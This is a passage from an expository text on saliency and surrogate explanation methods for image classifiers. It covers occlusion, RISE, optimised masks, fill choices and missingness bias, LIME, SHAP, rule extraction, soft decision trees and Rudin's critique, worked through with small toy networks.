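The methods described so far were designed mainly for convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. An additional classification token collects information from the others, and the class scores depend on its final state. In each layer, an operation called attention replaces a token's content with a mixture of information from all the tokens, using weights that the network computes separately for each image. After several layers, the token at a given position no longer describes only its own patch, so it is risky to read a late layer as a map of the image, as Grad-CAM does.

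Attention weights show how much each token drew on the others, so they can be read as a saliency map, but Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, consider them only partial and insufficient evidence about the decision. They describe two ways to explain a trained transformer. Attention rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema, combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much information from each patch reached the final token. Other researchers have extended LRP to pass relevance through attention.

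Jeanneret and colleagues instead changed the network. In their Hindered Transformer, the tokens for image patches never exchange information, and only the classification token collects information from them. Its final state is a sum of separate contributions from the patches, so applying the last layer's weights to each contribution gives a saliency map, much as in CAM. The values in the map add up to the class score. The researchers tested the design on six datasets, including ImageNet, and report better maps than existing explanation methods for transformers produce, but somewhat lower accuracy. The approach can't explain a transformer already in use, because the developer has to train the restricted network from scratch.

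## Making a saliency map by altering the image

Gradient methods require access to the network's parameters. A researcher who can only submit images and read the outputs can still make a saliency map by altering parts of an image and recording how the output changes. Gilpin and colleagues treat this as the standard example of a saliency map, and the gradient as a way to get one with less computation when the parameters are available. Altering the image requires running the network many more times, and the researcher has to decide what to put in place of each removed part.

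### Sliding a square across the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. Their method, called occlusion, works as follows:

1. Run the intact photograph and note the output for the class.
2. Cover a square in one corner with grey and run the network again.
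3. Record the drop in the output at the square's position.
4. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels and repeat until it has crossed the whole photograph.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of the correct class. The dog's ball was still visible, and the top answer became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus also recorded how the activation of one unit changed as the square moved. In a photograph of a car, the unit with the strongest response in its layer responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. A map for the output and a map for a unit can therefore mark different parts of the same photograph.

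The number of runs depends on how far the square moves each time. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs plus one for the intact image. Moving the square one pixel at a time would increase the 441 runs to 25,921.

### Why occlusion and the gradient disagree about network A

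Blacking out either patch of network A's test image, (1, 0.5), lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, so occlusion assigns 0.5 to each patch, whereas the gradient, (0, 1), gives weight only to the second.

Both results are calculated correctly, but they disagree because of saturation. Dimming the first patch from 1 doesn't change the score until the patch's brightness reaches 0.5, after which the score falls steadily to 0. The gradient measures only the slope at the starting point, while occlusion compares the score at the starting point with the score at the end.

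Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, argue that the meaning of an explanation depends on which changes to the image it considers. Their example is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its gradient is the same for every photograph, so the gradient can't show what mattered in a particular one.

Occlusion values don't have to add up to the score. Here they total 1, twice the score, because removing either patch reduces the score to 0.

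### Regions that can stand in for each other

Occlusion makes the opposite mistake when either of two regions is enough to produce the score. Suppose a network outputs the brightness of the brighter of two patches, and both patches are white. The score is 1, and it stays at 1 when either patch alone is blacked out. Occlusion therefore assigns no importance to either patch, although blacking out both would reduce the score to 0. The same could happen in a photograph of a ski resort with two chairlifts. Covering the squares in pairs would reveal the problem, but 441 positions make 97,020 pairs. Shapley values address the problem more systematically by averaging over combinations of regions.

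A larger square may cover both regions if they are close together, but it makes the map coarser, since the score drops wherever the square overlaps anything important. A small square can miss important regions altogether because, as Petsiuk and colleagues note, a good classifier can often fill in a small missing area from its surroundings. Trying more than one size is useful because a region that matters only under a large square may contain several pieces of evidence that can replace one another.

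### RISE

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many regions at once, in random combinations:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, each equally likely.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the photograph, then crop it at a random offset. The result is a mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which darkens some areas, and run the network.
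4. Repeat with N masks, and average the masks, weighting each by the probability that the network gave to the class.

The value of the map at pixel u is:

S(u) = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>c</sub>(x ⊙ M<sub>k</sub>) × M<sub>k</sub>(u)

Here M<sub>k</sub> is the k-th mask, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, p<sub>c</sub> is the probability of the class, and E[M] is the average mask value, which is 0.5 with these settings. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes S(u) more simply as the average probability over the masks that keep pixel u, apart from the smoothing. A pixel with no influence therefore gets the overall average instead of zero, so only the differences within a map are informative.

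Each of the two small networks has only four possible masks, and its score can replace the probability. For network A at (1, 0.5), the score is 0.5 if the mask keeps both patches and 0 otherwise, so each patch gets 0.25. For the network that computes the larger brightness, each white patch gets 1, while an irrelevant third patch would get 0.75. So RISE detects the two interchangeable patches that occlusion missed.

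Petsiuk and colleagues chose a coarse grid because switching single pixels on and off can make the output vary erratically and would allow far too many combinations to sample. Even a 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion combinations. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some of their maps still had noisy backgrounds. But the maps can be informative. When ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep.

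### Searching for the smallest mask

Fong and Vedaldi looked for a single mask that removes as little as possible while lowering the class probability as much as possible. The mask value m(u) is 1 where the photograph stays intact and 0 where the replacement takes over completely. They minimise the sum of three terms:

λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>u</sub> (1 − m(u)) + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>u</sub> |∇m(u)|<sup>β</sup> + E<sub>τ</sub>[p<sub>c</sub>(Φ(x<sub>τ</sub>, m))]

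The first term penalises the area removed. The second, called total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The third is the probability of the class after the alteration Φ, averaged over small random shifts τ of the photograph. A variant searches instead for the smallest region that is enough to preserve the probability.

The second term and the random shifts are included because a network can respond strangely to unnatural patterns, and an unconstrained search will find them. One faulty mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp marks in the sky instead of covering the pole. As a further safeguard, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a small mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it.

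Their method showed that a classifier relied more on the spoon than on the jar to recognise chocolate sauce. They confirmed this by covering each object directly, and found that the training images for the class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. The method worked poorly on very small objects, because the penalties favour masks suited to larger ones. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids balancing the penalties by fixing the mask's area in advance and looking for the best mask of that size.

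The search may also have more than one solution. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) applied the same penalties to the related problem of finding pixels whose removal would raise the probability of a class, and obtained different masks on different runs. In Network A, for example, removing either patch is equally good if black is the replacement and the area penalty is small. A search that starts from the intact image follows the gradient and removes the second patch, while one that starts with the first patch almost black removes the first. Each mask shows a real way to eliminate the score, but doesn't show that removing the other patch would also work.

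| Method | Setting | Runs of the network per map | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients |
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square, steps of 8 | 442 forward | Outputs |
| Optimised mask | 300 steps, one shift per step | 300 forward, 300 backward | Gradients |
| RISE | 7 by 7 grid | 4,000 to 8,000 forward | Outputs |

The optimised mask belongs in this section because it alters the image, but it needs backpropagation through the network, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out. RISE still takes a lot of computation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks per image. For ResNet, 8,000 runs take about 80 trillion operations, and the total grows in proportion to the size of the model. If a provider offers a large model only through an online interface, each mask also requires a separate request,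 and the interface has to return a probability as well as an answer.

### Choosing what replaces a removed region

A photograph can't have a hole in it, so every method in the table except the gradient has to put something in place of the removed region. For network A at (1, 0.5), the choice changes the occlusion map completely:

| Replacement for the removed patch | Score without the first patch | Score without the second patch | Credit to each patch |
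|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| White (1) | 0.5 | 1 | (0, −0.5) |
| The other patch's brightness | 0.5 | 1 | (0, −0.5) |
| The average of both patches (0.75) | 0.5 | 0.75 | (0, −0.25) |

The fourth row is a simple form of interpolation, which fills a region using the pixels around it, and the fifth resembles a strong blur. All the altered images are ordinary inputs for network A, so the differences come entirely from what each replacement tests, such as the effect of making a patch black or of making it look like its neighbour.

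Sometimes users choose a replacement without realising it. Most classifiers rescale the pixel values before the first layer, often by subtracting an average. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that RISE's masks, when applied after this step, use zero on the new scale as the replacement. If the rescaling subtracts the average colour, zero is that colour, so the masks fade regions to it instead of to black.

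### Images unlike the training data

Altering a real photograph may also produce an image unlike anything in the training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran them through a ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the remaining picture. Once a quarter of the photograph was black, most predictions had little to do with the original object. They also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least salient squares first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause.

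Other fills, including the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but left some of the evidence in place, since the researchers could still roughly recognise the objects in fully blurred photographs. The bias appeared at every square size from 14 to 56 pixels but was weaker for the largest.

This bias affects the finished maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations of the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the most important regions agreed hardly more often than random choices would. They also tested Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks with black as the replacement. Removing the regions the masks marked changed the network's answers about as quickly as removing random ones. But the test also blacked out squares, so it had the same bias and is not conclusive evidence against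 the masks.

The outline of the hole can also give the classifier information. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon.

### Generated replacements

A more elaborate solution is inpainting, in which a second network fills the hole with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) combined inpainting with existing methods, including LIME and Fong and Vedaldi's mask. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) updated the LIME version with a newer inpainting network, LaMa. In a photograph of a band-aid, LIME ranked the band-aid as the most important region when LaMa filled the holes, but not with any of the eight simple colour fills tested.

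They also measured how far the altered images were from real ones by comparing a classifier's activations on both. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's usual fill (the average colour of each region) and 56.5 for DeepFill (the inpainting network that Agarwal and Nguyen had used). Generated content can therefore be less realistic than a flat colour.

Realistic inpainting can also put back what the mask was meant to remove. When Lindl and colleagues masked some rose hips, LaMa redrew them from slivers of fruit left at the edge of the mask. Extending the mask by 8 pixels solved this. A similar problem could be harder to fix in a photograph of a ski slope, where an inpainting network given the skiers and chairlift would probably fill any hole in the snow with more snow. The map would then show the snow as unimportant even if the classifier relied on it.

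LaMa raised the time for one explanation from 4.4 seconds to about 12, and the rankings of regions were slightly less consistent between runs than with a flat colour. Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, produce better pictures but take longer still. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) limited the replaced area to half of the image because the diffusion model often filled larger holes with another object.

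Some researchers choose the new content deliberately. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical work that replaces lesions with healthy tissue, which gives the removal a clear meaning. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It uses a second model to list objects whose presence or absence would make the correct answer false, and a diffusion model to fill the region accordingly. This tests whether different content in the region could change the answer, not whether the original content supported it.

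### Removing a region without replacing it

Vision transformers offer a way around the problem because they can process fewer tokens than usual. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the removed squares, and the transformer mostly kept its answer or gave a related one. Like a partly blacked-out image, a partial set of tokens is unlike the training data, but retraining the transformer with half its tokens missing hardly changed its behaviour. Retraining the ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images did reduce its bias, but a saliency map made with the retrained network would explain that network instead of the original.

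In the breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared covering patches with black squares to attention masking, which prevents a transformer from using the removed patches. As the researchers removed patches in random order, the model's confidence averaged 0.355 with black squares and 0.512 with attention masking, so much of the drop with black squares came from the squares themselves.

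Neither technique is available to someone who can only submit images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a transformer that correctly found a brain tumour in a scan but answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas, even though the tumour was still visible. They leave the model unchanged and correct its class scores z to Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected answer for an altered image matches the original answer for the intact one.

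This correction takes little computation and made LIME and SHAP explanations of the scans more accurate by the paper's measure. But it is fitted to recover the original answer even when the black squares cover the tumour, so it could also hide some of the real effect of removing evidence.

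## Fitting a simpler model that imitates the network

Occlusion and RISE both produce a list of altered images with the network's output for each. A researcher can also fit a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to such a list. The surrogate may imitate the network only on variations of one photograph, as in LIME, or on a whole dataset, as a decision tree can. A researcher can check the surrogate's answers against the network's. They can also measure how complicated the surrogate is, for instance by counting the terms in the formula, and Gilpin and colleagues consider this an attraction of surrogates.

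### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works for text and tables as well as images. The steps for a photograph, with the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe, are:

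1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An ImageNet photograph yields about 60.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every segment has an even chance of being on or off. A segment that is off takes on its own average colour.
3. Run the copies through the network and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
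5. Fit a linear formula with one coefficient for each segment, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.
6. Highlight the segments with the largest positive coefficients, usually five, and check how well the formula fits.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ<sub>z</sub> π<sub>x</sub>(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the network's output, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros showing which segments are on, and π<sub>x</sub>(z) is the copy's weight. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for formulas with up to K segments and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K segments exactly would take too long, so they first selected K segments with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives most coefficients to zero, and then fitted the coefficients by least squares. By default, the software instead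 uses ridge regression, which keeps every segment and shrinks the coefficients slightly.

With s of d segments off, the default weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

The weight depends only on how many segments are off. The kernel width ν (0.25 by default) controls how quickly the weight falls as that number grows.

In one example, Google's Inception network gave a photograph showing an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that such an explanation can increase a user's trust even when the answer is wrong, because it shows that the mistake is reasonable.

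They also acknowledged that switching segments on and off can't explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone is in every segment. They added that if the network's output is far from linear even near the photograph, there may be no linear formula that is faithful to it. They therefore suggested estimating how well the formula fits the network's outputs on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula reproduces.

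"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested faithfulness directly by training text classifiers that used at most ten words from any one review, so the correct explanation was known. LIME found over 90% of those words on average. For an image classifier, the correct explanation isn't known, and the input isn't already divided into units like words.

### The husky and the wolf

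The best-known demonstration of LIME used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately made bad. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, ran them through the early layers of Inception, and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the activations. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

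The subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

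| Answer | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME clearly made the snow easier to notice, but the experiment had no control group, so some students might have changed their minds just from seeing the two mistakes a second time. The fault was also unusually easy to show, since snow fills whole segments. A classifier that relied on the shade of the fur would have been harder to expose, because highlighting the animal would look like a correct explanation.

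### Shapley values

LIME's weights are a practical choice with no theory behind them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which derives the weights from the Shapley value. SHAP treats the segments of the photograph as players in a game and the class score as the payoff they share.

Suppose the segments appear one at a time, in some order, until the photograph is complete. Each segment gets credit for the change in the score when it appears. Since that change depends on which segments are already there, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

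φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of segments that leaves out segment i. M is the total number of segments, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the score when only the segments in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the segments in which exactly those in S come before i.

Take network A at (1, 0.5), with 0 for an absent patch. The two patches can be added in either order. Whichever patch is added first leaves the score at 0, and the other then raises it to 0.5. Each patch's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

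Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number for each segment present, only Shapley values satisfy three requirements together. *Local accuracy* means that the numbers, plus a constant, add up to the output for the intact photograph. *Missingness* means that a segment absent from the original gets zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a segment contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other segments, its value doesn't fall. A later impossibility theorem limits what a user can infer about the model's behaviour from such properties.

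These guarantees don't specify v(S). Lundberg and Lee defined it as the average output over all images that agree with the photograph on the segments in S. Nobody can compute this average exactly for photographs, so they simplified it by assuming that the segments are independent and, if necessary, that the model is linear. Under both assumptions, an average value can replace each missing segment. A Shapley value for an image therefore depends on what replaces the missing segments, just as an occlusion map depends on what replaces the covered region.

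An exact calculation also needs the score for every combination of segments, and 60 segments have 2<sup>60</sup> combinations, more than a billion billion. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) reduces the number by dividing the image into quarters, running the network on all 16 combinations of them, and subdividing only the quarters with a positive value. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, this takes at most 160 runs for each relevant pixel. The result matches the exact Shapley values only in problems where one region is enough for a positive answer, such as finding an infected cell among healthy ones. FastSHAP trains a second network to estimate the values instead.

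### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values from the same kind of regression as LIME. It drops the complexity penalty and gives a copy with k of M segments on the weight

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from M. The formula divides by zero for the intact photograph and for the copy with everything off, so both weights are infinite. In practice, the user requires the formula to match the network exactly on those two copies and fits the rest. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats LIME and KernelSHAP as two settings of one procedure, local function approximation, which consists of choosing a class of simple models, a way of altering the input and a measure of error.

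With four segments, the weights are:

| Segments on | LIME, default width | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

LIME gives a copy of the image less weight the more segments it has turned off. KernelSHAP gives a copy with only one segment on as much weight as a copy with only one off, and the least weight to copies with about half their segments on. A nearly empty image looks little like the photograph, but it shows what a segment contributes when it is one of the first to be added.

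If the user can run every combination, the regression gives the exact Shapley values. Otherwise it estimates them from a sample of combinations. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared this estimate with averaging over randomly chosen orders and found the regression much more accurate for the same effort. The test used two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 of 100 features, so it doesn't show how many samples a photograph needs.

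### Three formulas for network A

Network A at (1, 0.5) has only four on-off combinations, so it is possible to see where each formula goes wrong. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

g = −0.125 + 0.25 × z1 + 0.25 × z2

where z1 and z2 are 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients equal the Shapley values. The next table compares the true scores with those from this formula, from LIME's default weights without the ridge penalty, and from KernelSHAP.

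| Score from | Both absent | One present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal weights | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| LIME weights | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, R² is 2/3. More samples can't improve the fit, because there are only four combinations. The error comes from the surrogate's linear form, in which adding the first patch must change the score by the same amount whether or not the second is present. In network A, adding the first patch raises the score by 0.5 if the second is present and has no effect otherwise. The formula 0.5 × z1 × z2 would fit perfectly, but a linear model has no product term, so it can't represent the need for both patches.

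LIME gives almost no weight to the copy with both patches absent, so the formula closely fits the other three and gives each patch a coefficient of about 0.5, as occlusion does. Weighted R² is then above 0.999, although the formula is wrong by 0.5 on the fourth copy. A high local-fit score therefore doesn't rule out an interaction that the formula leaves out.

Shapley values can also be the same for opposite rules. Given two white patches, network A has a score of 1 because both are lit, and each patch gets a Shapley value of 0.5. The score and Shapley values are the same for a network that outputs the brightness of the brighter patch, although either patch would be enough on its own. To tell the two networks apart, a user has to look at their scores for the separate combinations of patches or fit a formula with products.

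### Segments, samples and kernel width

The user's choices can change a LIME explanation as much as the network does. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the effects of these choices by applying LIME to functions simple enough that the correct explanation is known.

A simple shape detector outputs 1 if all the pixels in the shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one segment, the surrogate correctly gives that segment a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. If the shape is spread over p segments, each gets about 1/2<sup>p−1</sup> when the kernel is wide. Two segments get about 0.5 each, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape. Five segments get about 0.06 each, whereas their Shapley values would be 0.2. Dividing an object into smaller segments can therefore make it seem less important than a single large patch of background.

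The default, which replaces each segment with its average colour, causes a different error. When the function is a weighted sum of the pixels, a segment's coefficient is the sum of each pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. A segment with an even colour barely changes when replaced, so its coefficient is close to zero. A smooth ski slope would receive almost no credit for "ski resort", even if the network relied entirely on it.

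The kernel width is supposed to keep the surrogate local, but with 60 segments, few of the sampled copies are close to the original. About 97% of them have between 22 and 38 segments off, with weights between 0.72 and 0.29, so the surrogate is fitted mostly to photographs with roughly half their content missing. These photographs cause the same bias as Jain and colleagues' black squares. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, a few classes such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze" dominated the top predictions for 100,000 of LIME's altered images with greyed-out segments. When an inpainting network filled the segments instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

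In the simplest form of instability, two runs on the same photograph give different results because the random copies differ. If the formula is typically wrong by 0.2 on a copy, each coefficient has a random error of about 2 × 0.2/√1000, or 0.013, with 1,000 equally weighted copies. Segments whose coefficients differ by less than that can easily swap ranks. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

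Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. Their bound on how many copies are sufficient is of little practical use, because it grows with the seventh power of the number of segments and contains the factor e<sup>4/ν²</sup>, which is about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> at the default width. Far fewer copies may be enough.

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that Tan and colleagues found two sources of uncertainty besides random sampling: how close the samples are to the input, and which input the user explains. Taking more samples doesn't remove either. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Explaining the Explainer* that a poor choice of parameters can make LIME miss important features even when the function is linear, so a stable explanation can still be wrong.

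Realistic fills made Lindl and colleagues' rankings slightly less consistent between runs, but in a test on 1,000 photographs, explanations from the inpainting version of LIME changed less than those from the original when the number of segments went from 50 to 150. Before relying on a particular segment, a user can repeat the analysis with new random copies, another segmentation and another fill to see whether the segment stays near the top.

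LIME can also agree with a gradient method. Garreau and Mardaoui summed integrated gradients over each of LIME's segments and compared the top five segments from each method. They measured overlap by dividing the number of segments in both lists by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, where chance would give about 0.05. The two methods disagree on Network A, since integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the patches 0 and 0.5.

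### Rules and decision trees for the whole network

LIME fits a new formula for every photograph, whereas a surrogate for the whole network is a single model that imitates the classifier on all the inputs of interest. Decision trees are popular surrogates because they reach each answer through a short series of tests.

There are two main ways to extract a tree or a set of rules. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box. TREPAN, for example, submits inputs to the network and uses the outputs to choose the best splits for a decision tree, as *NN2Rules* (2022) explains. *Decompositional* methods examine the neurons. An early one, KT, finds the thresholds at which each neuron becomes active, turns them into if-then rules, and merges these until they refer only to the network's inputs.

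Merging the rules makes these methods computationally demanding. CRED, which handles networks with one hidden layer, first builds trees that predict the output from the hidden neurons, then trees that predict the hidden neurons from the inputs. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen extended this to many layers in *DeepRED*. DeepRED also removes unimportant inputs before building its trees. According to Gilpin and colleagues, its trees can be closely faithful to the network but also very large, and the method needs a lot of time and memory. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the running time can grow exponentially. A successor, REM-D, merges rules as soon as it generates them and produces smaller and more faithful rule sets, but its worst-case running time is also exponential.

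Suppose network A answers "lit" when its score is above 0.4. A tree with two questions, "Is x1 above 0.4?" and "Is x2 above 0.4?", gives the same answer for every possible image but doesn't show how the network computes it. In terms of the hidden units, the condition is h1 − h2 > 0.4. An ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate this condition with rules such as "h1 above 0.5 and h2 below 0.1" or "h1 above 0.7 and h2 below 0.3", and it needs more rules for every gain in accuracy. The resulting tree follows the computation but is long and hard to read.

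Photographs pose a further problem because a question about one pixel's brightness means little to a person. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) therefore advises extracting rules from the activations of an intermediate layer. These rules refer to units, so a user still has to find out what those units respond to.

Faster algorithms may be possible. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes a way to convert networks into decision trees in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The method uses the network's internal structure as well as its outputs, and its guarantee covers only networks whose internal activations have a suitable form. Another approach changes the network during training so that a small tree can imitate it, but this doesn't help with a network already in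 use.

### The soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, designed a tree that asks about the whole image at once. Each branching point has a filter w with one weight for each pixel, and a bias b. It sends the image x to the right with probability

p = σ(β × (x·w + b))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how decisive the branching is. Each end point, or leaf, holds a fixed list of class probabilities. The tree's answer comes from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

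The tree learned all its filters and leaves together by gradient descent, with a penalty that discouraged branching points from sending nearly every image the same way. Its training targets came from a technique called distillation, which combined the correct labels with the probabilities the network assigned to each answer, including the wrong ones.

| Dataset | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Network |
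|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 (board positions) | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter (measurements of printed capitals) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Distillation improved the tree each time, but the tree remained less accurate than the network. On MNIST it made about four times as many mistakes. The difference between their accuracies means that the tree disagreed with the network on at least 2.45% of test examples for MNIST and 14.9% for Letter. The actual disagreement could be higher, since the two can also make different mistakes.

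The filters are sometimes easy to read. In a smaller tree with four levels, one branching point only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter detected ink in the two places where an 8 closes the gaps in a 3. But the tree in the table has eight levels and 256 leaves. To explain how it classifies one digit, a reader has to examine eight filters, each with 784 weights. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, each filter would have 150,528 weights.

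Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree as the classifier, not as a description of the network. They thought it wise to stop trying to understand decisions through individual hidden units. They wrote that the tree imitates the network's function but "works in a completely different way".

### Finite-state machines from a network's memory

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018), which Bau and colleagues cited, describes a different kind of surrogate, for networks that play video games rather than image classifiers. Such a network stores its memory in a list of numbers, the hidden state, and the goal was to replace this list with a small number of distinct states.

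The conversion takes four steps:

1. Let the network play, and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each screen.
2. Train two small networks to compress the states and the features into codes made up of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. Insert these into the original network, so that all information passes through the codes. If the network now plays worse, train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
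4. List the codes that occur and the transitions between them, then merge those that are equivalent.

The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine with an action attached to each state. The machine for Pong shrank from 373 states and 372 observations to 3 states and 10 observations with no loss of score. Each observation led to the same action whatever the previous state, which showed that the network didn't use its memory. In Bowling, the network ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of moves, which was not obvious from watching it play.

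The conversion partly failed on two games. The best machine for Breakout scored 423 points, compared with the network's 773, and in Space Invaders the best score fell from 1,820 to 1,430. In Breakout, the player has to press a button after clearing the first board. That moment was rare in the recordings, and the machine never pressed it. An average measure of fidelity can easily miss such a failure.

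Koul and colleagues contrasted their finite-state machines with earlier ones that were separate from the network and served only as a proxy for its behaviour. Their machines are built from the network's own hidden states, so the label "surrogate" fits them less well than it fits LIME. It fits TCAV poorly for a similar reason. However, the Breakout machines scored between 25 and 85 before further training and between 377 and 423 after it, so the final machine describes a modified network. A person must also work out what the machine's states and observations mean.

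### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects using surrogates to explain important decisions. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, people could use it instead. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust either model.

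Rudin's other argument is that even when the outputs agree, the surrogate may use different features from the model it imitates. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model might therefore need race to imitate a tool that doesn't use it. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

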